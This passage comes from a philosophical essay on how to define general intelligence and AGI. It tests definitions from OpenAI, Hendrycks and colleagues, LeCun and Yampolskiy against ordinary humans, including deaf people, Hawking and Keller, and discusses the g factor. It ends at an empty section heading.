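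The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of experts and experienced forecasters used a standard that is demanding in a different way. It requires a machine to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. One professional in ten is that good in any single occupation, but no actual human could be that good in all of them. Even if there were only a hundred such occupations and each took five years to master, a person would need 500 years to learn them all, and would have to remember the early ones while learning the rest. An idealised human with a very long life and an excellent memory might meet the definition.

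Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart also describe several less demanding tests. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which requires programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The programs need only perform acceptably, but nobody can do every job acceptably, so any individual would still fail. However, Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do, and on that scale a person would get a low score rather than simply fail. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed that a machine should turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. A few people could do that with luck, but hardly any ordinary people could. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should go into an average American home and make coffee. Most adults could do this, and it is the only one of these standards that an ordinary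 human would clearly meet.

### A milestone or a mind

Someone who uses one of the more demanding definitions can reply that it is meant to mark the point at which machines could take over most jobs, or at which they become dangerous, and was never meant to describe a mind. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a bus driver qualifies. Aguilera Briones takes a similar approach to definitions in general, asking what requirements a concept of AGI would have to meet to serve its purpose and which candidates meet them.

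A composite human is often the right standard for an economic milestone. A hospital considering a machine to read X-rays will compare it with radiologists, and a publisher that wants a novel translated from Finnish will compare a machine with Finnish translators. An economy combines the skills of millions of specialists, and to replace them all, machines have to match each one at their own job. The fact that no single person could do this is therefore no objection to using the standard for this purpose.

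However, this reply defends the definition only as a milestone. A thousand separate programs could each do one kind of work better and more cheaply than people and be unable to do anything else. If they covered every task between them, they would meet the AI Impacts definition, which refers to machines in the plural. Working life would change completely, yet none of the programs would be more general than a chess computer. "Better and cheaper than workers at every task" would therefore fail as a definition of general intelligence, because it would exclude the bus driver, who has general intelligence, while machines without it could meet the definition.

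AI Impacts avoids some of the confusion by giving its milestone its own name. OpenAI calls its milestone "artificial general intelligence", so readers may infer that a machine that doesn't meet the Charter's standard lacks something that people have, although people don't meet it either.

The Charter's standard also covers only some of what people use their minds for. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart note the objection that the standard treats other kinds of work as less valuable. Someone who looks after two small children and a confused parent, unpaid, has to plan, negotiate, improvise and read other people's moods. An account of general intelligence has to include such work, even if a measure of effects on the labour market can leave it out. In the later paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that giving economic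 value priority is contentious even as a goal for research.

A milestone can also require more abilities than its purpose does. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion uses only one of the abilities in his definition, designing machines. A machine far better than any engineer at designing machines might set off the explosion even if it couldn't follow a film or comfort a friend. Someone watching for the explosion could notice it too late if they waited for a machine to surpass people at everything.

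Small differences in wording also matter. According to Aguilera Briones, researchers' median estimate for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, but they gave the full automation of labour an even chance only by 2116. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so one would expect the dates to be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents weren't applying the definitions literally.

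### Evidence and requirements

Superhuman results can be excellent evidence of general intelligence, but general intelligence doesn't require them. Winning an Olympic marathon proves that someone can run, but most people who can run will never win one.

Invented numbers can illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose that one in a thousand systems with general intelligence makes a revolutionary scientific discovery, but only one in a million systems without it does. You start out 50% confident that a particular system has general intelligence. If it makes such a discovery, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour, and your confidence should rise to 99.9%. If it doesn't, your confidence should stay just under 50%, because almost no system of either kind would have made one. Chen and colleagues likewise treat such discoveries as strong evidence of general intelligence, but not as a requirement for it.

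The more easily something without general intelligence could get a result, the weaker that result is as evidence of general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a special-purpose machine could play world-class chess, which might have seemed to require a broad intellect before anyone had built a good chess program. After that, a win at chess was little evidence of what else a machine could do.

An average can also be misleading. Suppose people score 70% in each of ten areas, while a machine scores 100% in eight of them and 10% in the other two. The machine's average is 82%, which is superhuman, but it can do almost nothing in two areas. Doing better than people in every area is much stronger evidence of general intelligence. If general intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth, and ordinary humans have enough of both, then anything that does better than they do across the whole range must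 have enough too. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would then be sufficient but not necessary for general intelligence. Someone who thinks general intelligence also requires something besides performance, such as a certain kind of inner process, need not accept this.

The results of a test like ARC-AGI-3 can count as evidence in the same way. A machine that finished all 25 public games at the first attempt would have done something few people could do, and this would be good evidence that it can work out unfamiliar rules, at least in small grid games. If it finished only ten, it would have done about as well as the people in the study, and its fifteen failures would not show that it lacks general intelligence unless similar failures show that those people lack it too.

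## Whether general intelligence can require similarity to humans

The exclusion argument can't rule out a general requirement of similarity to humans, because every human meets it, so Chen and colleagues use a different argument against it. In a passage that Will Conner quotes at Daily Nous, they say that people would attribute intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. Johnson reports that they want to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have because of how they evolved.

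### The argument from aliens

The argument applied to the human brain is that an alien could be competent across many kinds of cognitive task, and so have general intelligence, even if nothing inside it resembled a human brain. A necessary condition has no possible exceptions, so general intelligence does not require likeness to a human brain.

The first step assumes that general intelligence is multiply realisable, meaning that systems with different materials and designs could all have it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter. The usual reason for believing in multiple realisability is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Functionalists think that memory and belief are like clocks, which can run on a spring, a quartz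 crystal or dripping water as long as they keep time.

Multiple realisability is a mathematical result for computation. The Long Now Foundation's *Life Intelligence Consciousness* credits Turing's 1936 paper with making precise the idea that endlessly many kinds of machine can compute the same function. Extending this to minds requires assuming that intelligence is defined by computation, or at least by function, which Turing's proof doesn't establish.

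The argument doesn't depend on all of functionalism, though, because it concerns only general intelligence. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* uses "biological naturalism" to mean the idea that only living systems are conscious. The paper defines consciousness and intelligence separately, and allows that life need not be based on carbon. Someone could therefore believe that no machine will ever be conscious and still accept everything the argument assumes about the alien.

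Turing set biology aside more practically, by having the judge in his 1950 test exchange typed messages with players she can't see or hear. A machine still has to write like a person to pass, and SelfAwarePatterns' *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025) mentions the criticism that this checks for humanity more than for intelligence. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do, and such a machine could fail his test. This is a problem only if passing is necessary for intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes Ned Block's well-known objection to the converse claim, that passing is sufficient.

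A definition of general intelligence that required being picked as the human in this test would exclude most of the people who competed against the language model GPT-4.5 in a 2025 experiment. Johnson reports that each judge talked to one person and one machine and had to pick the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so the people competing against it won only 27% of the time.

Since nobody has met an alien, animals would make better counterexamples. SelfAwarePatterns points out that octopuses come from a line that separated from ours about 600 million years ago, and have a radically different nervous system. People think octopuses are intelligent because of what they do, but it is debatable whether they are competent at enough kinds of task to have *general* intelligence. The case for apes is stronger, but their brains are a lot like ours. The argument therefore has to rely on imaginary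 cases, because the animals that differ most from us are also those whose general intelligence is most disputable.

Some writers on extraterrestrial life think that any intelligence would need problem-solving mechanisms much like ours, because physics leaves few alternatives. If they are right, the alien in the argument is impossible. But that would be a discovery about what can produce general intelligence, and it wouldn't belong in a definition of the term, just as the definition of "magnet" doesn't include the fact that only a few materials can be magnetised.

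The argument also doesn't show that a machine which behaves like the alien is intelligent. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024), writing about consciousness, think we can reasonably assume that an alien who steps out of a spaceship and greets us is conscious, but reasonably doubt that a robot designed to mimic people is, even if the two behave with equal sophistication. If the same is true of intelligence, we need more evidence before calling such a robot intelligent, but that doesn't make likeness to humans part of general intelligence.

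### Mechanism, body and culture

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it acts like us and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. They also ask who "us" is. To a typical member of a rich, industrialized society, a hunter-gatherer's intelligence is less familiar than a neighbour's.

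Requiring similarity to humans raises the exclusion argument again. A system can resemble people in its mechanism, body, culture or profile of abilities, and people differ from one another in all four. The more exactly a definition specifies the resemblance, the more likely it is to exclude someone who plainly has general intelligence.

A definition that requires a particular mechanism can exclude some humans. Requiring neurons excludes none, but requiring mental images excludes people who report never having any. These people plan journeys and read novels like everybody else, and many are surprised to learn that others mean "picture it" literally.

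A definition of general intelligence could require the ability to move about and handle things, or it could require only having done so at some time. Chen and colleagues conclude that motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence, citing Stephen Hawking, who for much of his career interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Hawking is a good counterexample to the first requirement but not to the second, because, as *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* points out, he had more than two decades of full use of his body before his illness began to weaken it. A brain in a vat could also meet the second requirement if it had once been in a working body.

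Conner objects that Chen and colleagues seem to compare Hawking with a brain in a vat, although Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative. He also thinks their charge of anthropocentrism is unfair. As he understands it, people who think intelligence needs a body don't mean a *human* body, and many of them call molluscs intelligent. They think a body is needed because general intelligence requires receiving feedback from one's surroundings and responding to it adaptively.

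This weaker requirement seems to me the one worth arguing about. Neither Hawking nor the alien refutes it, because Hawking met it and the radio alien does too, if it listens to the replies and changes what it transmits. Chen and colleagues' other case, an entity that answers any question accurately but never acts, is a better test. They say people would regard it as profoundly intelligent. They may be right, but Conner notices that the cases are about intelligence, whereas the claim at issue is about *general* intelligence, and people might well call something intelligent without calling it generally intelligent.

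Cultural requirements are easier to judge. Most of the people who have ever lived couldn't read. A definition that requires literacy excludes a woman who can identify several hundred plants, track an injured antelope for a day, settle a quarrel between cousins and keep children listening to the end of a long story. Her abilities cover many kinds of task, and she lacks a skill she could have been taught, so excluding her confuses schooling with general intelligence.

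### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

The most detailed attempt to specify a human profile of abilities is the definition Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. It requires a machine to match or exceed a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory divides broad abilities such as reasoning into narrow ones such as induction.

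Hendrycks and colleagues test ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and count a score of 100% as AGI. The tasks include predicting what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, recalling yesterday's grocery list, planning a trip with awkward flight connections and finding the typos in a passage. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two scores, with none for a later model or for a person.

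The last column below gives the highest score that a woman born deaf, who signs but doesn't speak, could expect if she got full marks in everything that doesn't depend on sound.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Deaf adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 8% |
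| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **88%** |

Auditory processing consists of recognizing speech (4%), speaking naturally (3%), hearing the sounds that make up words (1%), keeping a rhythm (1%) and judging music (1%). She loses all 10%, plus 2% for working memory of voices and other sounds. She could lose another 3%, because one task for cross-modal memory (2%) involves following pictures and sounds at once, and one of the speed tests (1%) requires picking out the angriest of several voices. A man who lost his hearing at forty and still speaks clearly might keep the 3% for speaking and score 91%.

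Both fall short of 100%, however clever they are. If the definition accurately describes the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, then no profoundly deaf person has that versatility, although many deaf people are well-educated adults. Hendrycks and colleagues don't apply their test to deaf people, and would surely reject this result. But they describe the ten abilities as "needed for AGI", and they call humans the only existing example of general intelligence. If a machine needs hearing to be generally intelligent, they should explain why a person doesn't.

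The result also conflicts with one of their own principles. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind itself and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". But tests of hearing depend on sensors, and speed tests depend on actuators when they require quick reactions or drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in twenty seconds. Hawking would have lost several points on those speed tests.

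One could repair the test by giving a deaf person equivalent tasks, such as understanding a signed story instead of a spoken one. That would be fair, but the requirement would then be to understand language in some form, and one could make the same allowance for a machine that can read but not hear. Alternatively, one could treat a score of 100% as sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary. The deaf adult would then no longer be a counterexample, but GPT-5's 57% would not show that it lacked general intelligence. To show that, one would have to argue from the particular abilities it lacked.

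Which abilities a person or system lacks matters more than the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. The deaf adult has almost the same total but can learn a new job, while the system would have to start again every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

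Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks that a simple average is too forgiving, because strength in one ability can make up for having none of another. He uses a family of averages instead. For scores s₁ to sₙ,

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and at p = −1 a single zero brings the result close to zero. At p = 0, where the formula is undefined, he uses the geometric mean, and he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. His final measure is the average of AGIₚ as p goes from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score to 24%.

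The same calculation gives the deaf adult in the table a score of about 37%. She loses more than half of her total because of one missing sense. Fourati argues that a mind needs a minimum of competence in every *essential* faculty, and that a severe weakness in one of them holds back the rest. This may be true of long-term memory, but it isn't true of hearing, and the formula treats all ten abilities alike. A stricter average makes the choice of list matter more, because a very low score on any one item can now sharply reduce the total.

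The test is also culturally specific. Its examples include questions about the president of the United States and the Civil Rights Movement, as well as English spelling and capitalization. A retired judge in Osaka who reads only Japanese would lose most or all of the 10% for reading and writing. Translation would not fully solve the problem, since Japanese has no capital letters. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and suggest adapting them to other languages and cultures. Like the signed story, this sensible change would make the definition less dependent on any particular kind of human.

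### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object more generally to treating the human profile as the standard, because every intelligent system, including humans, has blind spots. We learn to speak easily but find abstract logic hard, can hold only a few things in mind at once and soon forget what we don't practise. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and nearly all our plans would fail in most places in the universe, including the deep sea and the middle of the sky. Humans designing a test will tend to give a lot of weight to what humans do well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard, since they presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling.

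Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. This resembles Legg and Hutter's account, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject combining performance across goals and environments into one score. Equally plausible formulas with different weights will rate the same system quite differently.

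Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman performance at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make. For example, researchers can make an image classifier miscategorize a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This counts against critics who take the errors as proof that classifiers don't understand anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence, even though they would look just as silly to a creature immune to them.

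I think Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that general intelligence doesn't require a human profile, and the example of the deaf adult supports this without any appeal to machines. Their doubts about a single scale rule out fewer comparisons than they may appear to. If Ann can do everything Ben can and many other things, she is more general than he is however we weight the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that people are less narrow than chess programs by almost any plausible measure. Such comparisons are enough to identify clear cases, but not to rank a person against an octopus.

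Their own account also requires choosing which goals and environments count. They conclude that a general intelligence can achieve a broad enough range of goals in a broad enough range of environments, relative to the goals and environments "of interest". Someone interested in what humans do can then use a list of human tasks, as long as she doesn't claim that the list is neutral.

The post *Beyond the Imitation Game* criticizes what it calls the "presumption of equivalence". It argues that autonomous machines may form their own goals and values, which would increasingly diverge from ours, and that human intelligence therefore can't serve as a benchmark for them. Even if this prediction comes true, it isn't obvious why it would make the benchmark unusable, since two people with opposite values can take the same driving test. The post defines general intelligence as a capacity to solve a broad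 range of complex problems consistently and flexibly, and we could test that in a system whose aims we found baffling, provided that it cooperated.

The philosopher Susan Schneider points out that requiring similarity to humans can also exclude a system for being too capable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that what she calls "strict AGI" must be behaviourally indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Schneider observes that chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" to meet this requirement, and so would a person who could name the weekday of any date in the last three centuries. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues avoids this problem because "match or exceed" sets a minimum for each ability and no maximum. A machine could therefore score 100% while being quite unlike any human.

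### Humans as the only agreed example

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their use of human psychology by saying that one has to look to the only existing example of general intelligence. This defense has considerable merit, since humans are the only clear case that almost everyone accepts.

A single example isn't enough to tell which of its features are essential. If the only boat anyone had ever seen was a leaky oak one with a red sail, people could describe it perfectly and still not know whether boats have to be made of wood. SelfAwarePatterns' *What Makes an Alien Intelligent?* (2014) quotes a New Yorker article about Denise Herzing, a researcher on dolphin behaviour, who warns against judging a creature's intelligence by its similarity to humans. She wants a measure without human bias that could detect intelligence in creatures without limbs, mouths or even brains.

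But humanity provides more than one example, because people differ in ways that serve as natural experiments. Deaf and blind people show that general intelligence doesn't require hearing or sight. Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear from the age of nineteen months, earned a degree at Radcliffe College and wrote a dozen books, so general intelligence doesn't require even one of the two senses. She could hardly have scored more than about three-quarters of the maximum on the test described above.

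Keller could still feel words spelled into her hand. General intelligence may require *some* way of finding out about the world, although no particular way is necessary, and a definition could include that requirement without excluding anybody discussed here. We also can't learn from human variation whether general intelligence requires features that all humans share, such as neurons and a metabolism. For those, we have to rely on animals, machines or the imaginary alien, about which people agree less.

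### Defining by human tasks

When critics object that language models have no bodies, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring a body reflects an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, finds this puzzling because their own informal definition is anthropocentric, since it refers to the tasks that a human can do. He argues that motor control is a core human cognitive ability, so an alien without it may be intelligent but doesn't have general intelligence as Chen and colleagues characterize it.

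The answer depends partly on how much of human cognition involves the body. Suppose a list contains 100 human cognitive tasks and "almost all" means at least 90. If only five require movement, the radio alien can do the other 95 and qualifies, so Chen and colleagues have not contradicted themselves. If twenty require movement, the alien can do only 80 and does not qualify. Twenty isn't an absurd figure, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel count grasping with five fingers among the things that require intelligence, and people spend much of the day on tasks like that.

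But if twenty of the tasks require actual movement, Hawking fails as well, and the exclusion argument applies to the definition that Chen and colleagues begin with. Story could answer that Hawking's brain could still plan movements and had lost only the means of carrying them out. Hawking would then pass, and the alien would still fail. But the requirement would then be the ability to plan movements, which one could test in a simulated body.

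Story has found a flaw in the informal definition, which doesn't settle which tasks are cognitive or how to count them. The flaw is less damaging to Chen and colleagues' later working account, which describes general intelligence in terms of sufficient breadth and depth. On that account, humans are an example of something that has enough of both, but this doesn't settle whether other examples must have the same abilities.

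A test can use humans as its standard of measurement without requiring similarity to humans. Engineers rate engines in horsepower, a unit that James Watt based on the work of horses, even though engines do not resemble horses. But power is a single quantity, which a horse and an engine can produce in entirely different ways, while a list of human tasks reflects the particular mix of abilities that humans have. The more closely the tasks follow the way people happen to do things, the more a high score depends on being like a person.

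Whether a definition requires similarity to humans therefore depends a great deal on how it describes the tasks. "Transcribe this recording" requires hearing, whereas "Find out what your neighbour wants and whether she is upset" requires understanding another person, which a deaf woman, a blind man and a physicist with a speech synthesizer can all do in different ways. A definition made up of tasks of the second kind, with some allowance for gaps, would still use humans to set the required level of competence, but it could admit a mind that had almost nothing else in common with them.

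## The view that humans are not generally intelligent

People who make the exclusion argument assume that ordinary humans have general intelligence, and they reject any definition that ordinary humans don't meet. A critic can instead keep the definition and reject the assumption. If general intelligence requires mastery of every task, and ordinary humans have not mastered every task, then ordinary humans lack general intelligence. Both arguments are valid, and the two sides can agree completely about what people can do.

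Chen and colleagues grant that this view is coherent but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That reason is questionable, because Demis Hassabis and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun had argued about the view in public two months before the comment appeared.

### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun gave his view in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck on 15 December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he made the same point and proposed the name "advanced machine intelligence" instead.

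LeCun's main example was chess, at which he said "we suck". A player who examines every possible move, every reply to it and so on must track a rapidly growing number of positions. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves and 729 million sequences of six. Computers can search very many of these, but people lack the speed and memory. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), LeCun thinks we overlook such limits because we are general only over the problems we can imagine, and there are many we can't imagine.

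Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the No Free Lunch theorem suggests. But he regarded the brain as an approximate Turing machine, which in theory could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

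LeCun and three co-authors replied in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that they are confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, as in Legg and Hutter's account, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. They argue that humans can do neither, because with finite memory, time and attention we can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

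Hassabis claimed that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough memory. They answer that it doesn't have enough, which is consistent with his claim.

Machines, too, can perform only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Suppose a task is to give the right yes-or-no answer for every setting of 300 switches. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ settings, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even a computer that used every atom to store one bit could represent only a negligible fraction of the possible tasks. If this limit makes humans specialised, it makes every possible machine specialised too.

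A commenter on the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* suggests that humans are general in the sense that they can learn "anything not everything". A school-leaver can become a nurse, a translator or a plumber, but she won't have time to become all three and a pilot as well. The distinction is a good one, because running out of time to learn everything doesn't make her abilities narrow, though "anything" is too strong, since there are tasks no human could learn.

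### Specialised by evolution

Goldfeder and colleagues think evolution equipped people for survival in the physical world and for little else. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. Computers slowly flood this landscape like water, reaching the peaks last.

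As evidence for this specialisation, Yampolskiy quotes François Chollet on a puzzle in which people plan a route through a set of cities. People do much worse when they have to find the longest route instead of the shortest, and a program that always goes to the farthest remaining city beats them at the longest-route version.

LeCun has a more drastic thought experiment, which Yampolskiy also quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cuts a baby's fibres and inserts a device that always scrambles their order in the same way. The brain still receives all the information, but LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people. He is probably right, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points in the scene. But a neuroscientist with a computer and a recording of the signals could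 probably work out the original order. Neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so fibres that tend to be active together probably belong together. A person could therefore solve this problem with the rest of her brain and some equipment, even if her visual cortex can't.

Chess is a weaker example. Goldfeder and colleagues write that "Magnus Carlsen is not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards, because it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. By the same reasoning, an Olympic sprinter is not objectively fast, because a cheetah is faster. More importantly, the comparison concerns depth in a single domain, whereas generality concerns breadth. Carlsen could lose every game to a program that can only play chess and still be much more general than the program. They also think that asking an educated adult to compose a symphony like Beethoven would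 expose the "hubris" of calling her intelligence general, but it would show only that she lacks Beethoven's skill.

Their claim about evolution is also hard to test as stated. People have learned to read, do calculus and fly aeroplanes, none of which helped our ancestors survive. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that these skills draw on evolved abilities such as vision, language and planning. They surely do, but then evolution prepared us for a very wide range of tasks. To test whether people can adapt to tasks outside that range, researchers have to say in advance which tasks those are. If they decide afterwards, based on what people learned well, no result could refute the claim.

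### The charge of circularity

Goldfeder and colleagues think people call humans general because an educated adult can do a wide range of things and because people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They object that both reasons involve "circularly defining generality in human terms, and then asserting humanity as its paradigm".

If "general" just means "able to do what humans do", then humans are trivially general, but a trivial truth can still be useful. From 1889 to 1960, a metal bar near Paris defined the metre. Nobody learned anything from hearing that the bar was one metre long, but people could use it to measure a table. Their only mistake would have been to take the definition as evidence that the bar was especially long or important.

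The charge is therefore fair against anyone who argues that humans are the most general minds possible because we define generality by human tasks. Chen and colleagues don't argue that. Their more careful account of generality requires sufficient breadth and depth, rather than the ability to do what humans do. We can see that a bus driver has more breadth than a thermostat without first deciding that people are the standard.

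### Three criteria and a replacement

Goldfeder and colleagues propose three criteria for a useful definition. It must be feasible, meaning that something could in theory satisfy it. It must be internally consistent, which for them means that a definition of something "general" must describe something truly general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

They argue that the popular definitions of AGI all fail. Legg and Hutter's isn't feasible, because nothing with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent, because it refers to a well-educated adult, whose cognition, they say, isn't general. The one in OpenAI's Charter can't be assessed, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

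The criticism of Legg and Hutter is odd, since their measure is a scale with no pass mark. The bigger problem is that the first two criteria together rule out every definition of general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues count a definition as infeasible if it covers everything computable and as inconsistent if it covers only a subset of tasks, and every definition does one or the other. Their result therefore follows from assuming that "general" means universal, which Hassabis denies.

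They recommend giving up the word and aiming for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, which avoids long checklists of existing skills and allows for machines that specialise. In their example, the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, because a system that does both will probably do each less well than a specialist.

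SAI meets the consistency criterion because it doesn't claim to be general. As worded, it doesn't quite meet the feasibility criterion, because plenty of people play noughts and crosses perfectly and no machine could learn to play it better. Changing the wording to "match or exceed" would solve this.

It is less clear that SAI can be assessed. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and Finnish in ten, and another learns Finnish in an hour and chess in ten. To say which adapts faster, one must decide how much each task matters. Other definitions face the same difficulty with tasks a system can already do. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but they say they have not precisely defined utility and leave that to other work.

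No human is an SAI, since nobody could learn to outdo the best humans at everything. But the exclusion argument doesn't count against the proposal, because Goldfeder and colleagues don't offer SAI as an account of general intelligence.

### Learning whatever another agent can learn

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, keeps the word "general" but denies that it applies to people. He asks the reader to imagine a company that announces an AI which can't multiply 317 by 913 or remember a phone number. The company explains that the AI is human-level and that most humans can't do these things either. He concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different, and defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn.

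Humans fail this test if some agent can learn a task that no human can. Yampolskiy's examples include working out a password from the sound of typing and telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke. Narrow AI systems could already do both in 2020. He suggests showing that a human could never learn such a task by estimating how long learning it would take and comparing that with a lifespan of 120 years. For instance, if a task required looking at ten billion examples, someone who looked at one per second without sleeping would need 317 years.

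Yampolskiy also concludes that AGI is the same thing as superintelligence. But his definition is even stricter, because no finite machine could meet it. Suppose a machine can store a trillion digits. It isn't general, because it can't learn a random sequence of 1.5 trillion digits, which a machine with twice the memory can. The larger machine isn't general either, because a machine with still more memory could learn a longer sequence. Yampolskiy only requires AGI to learn what an agent could learn *efficiently*, but this doesn't exclude such sequences, because memorising digits can take little longer than reading them.

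If the machine may add memory whenever it runs out, then a person should be allowed notebooks and computers, but Yampolskiy's argument is about people without computers. Alternatively, "another agent" could mean only agents that exist. A machine might then qualify, but it would stop being general as soon as somebody built another that could learn something it couldn't.

Yampolskiy uses another term, "limited domain generality", for agents that are general over some domains and not others, and he says that dolphins, elephants, mice and humans all have it. The generality he attributes to humans is therefore close to what Chen and colleagues call general intelligence.

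### Trade-offs and the g factor

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has a different reason for denying that general intelligence exists. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, she argues that different problems need different cognitive abilities, which can be in tension. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, which also makes them poor long-term planners. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Howard Gardner for a related view. He thought that people are ready to perform various specific intellectual operations, and rejected the older idea that they have flexible, all-purpose mechanisms for processing information.

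Trade-offs like these make it hard to be the best at everything, but they don't prevent anyone from being competent at many things. A decathlete who builds muscle for the shot put will run the 1,500 metres more slowly. She will probably lose to a specialist in each of her ten events, but she is still an all-round athlete. Gopnik would have a strong case against general intelligence if it had to be a single ability that solves every problem, but a collection of separate abilities can provide it if it means competence across many kinds of task. Chen and colleagues allow for this when they write that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, with different levels and profiles.

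The g factor does not by itself show that people have a single general ability, because it describes differences between people and may not correspond to anything inside an individual. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause the pattern.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how scores on different mental tests could correlate without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will have a correlation of about 25/50, or 0.5. On a battery of ten such tests, a single statistical factor would account for about 55% of the differences in scores, although nobody in this example has a general ability. Other theories explain the correlations by abilities that help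 one another develop, as when wide reading improves vocabulary and a better vocabulary makes reading easier.

A strong g factor doesn't require the individuals in a population to be capable. Krakauer tested 19 language models on five tests and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the differences in their scores, whereas 40–60% is typical in people. One reason is that early models were bad at everything and later ones were good at everything.

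*Turing cycles* cites the history of intelligence testing as a warning against treating intelligence as a single thing. That is a good reason not to use the g factor to support the premise that ordinary humans have general intelligence. But the premise doesn't depend on the g factor, because bus drivers would be just as competent if it did not exist.

### What "general" has to cover

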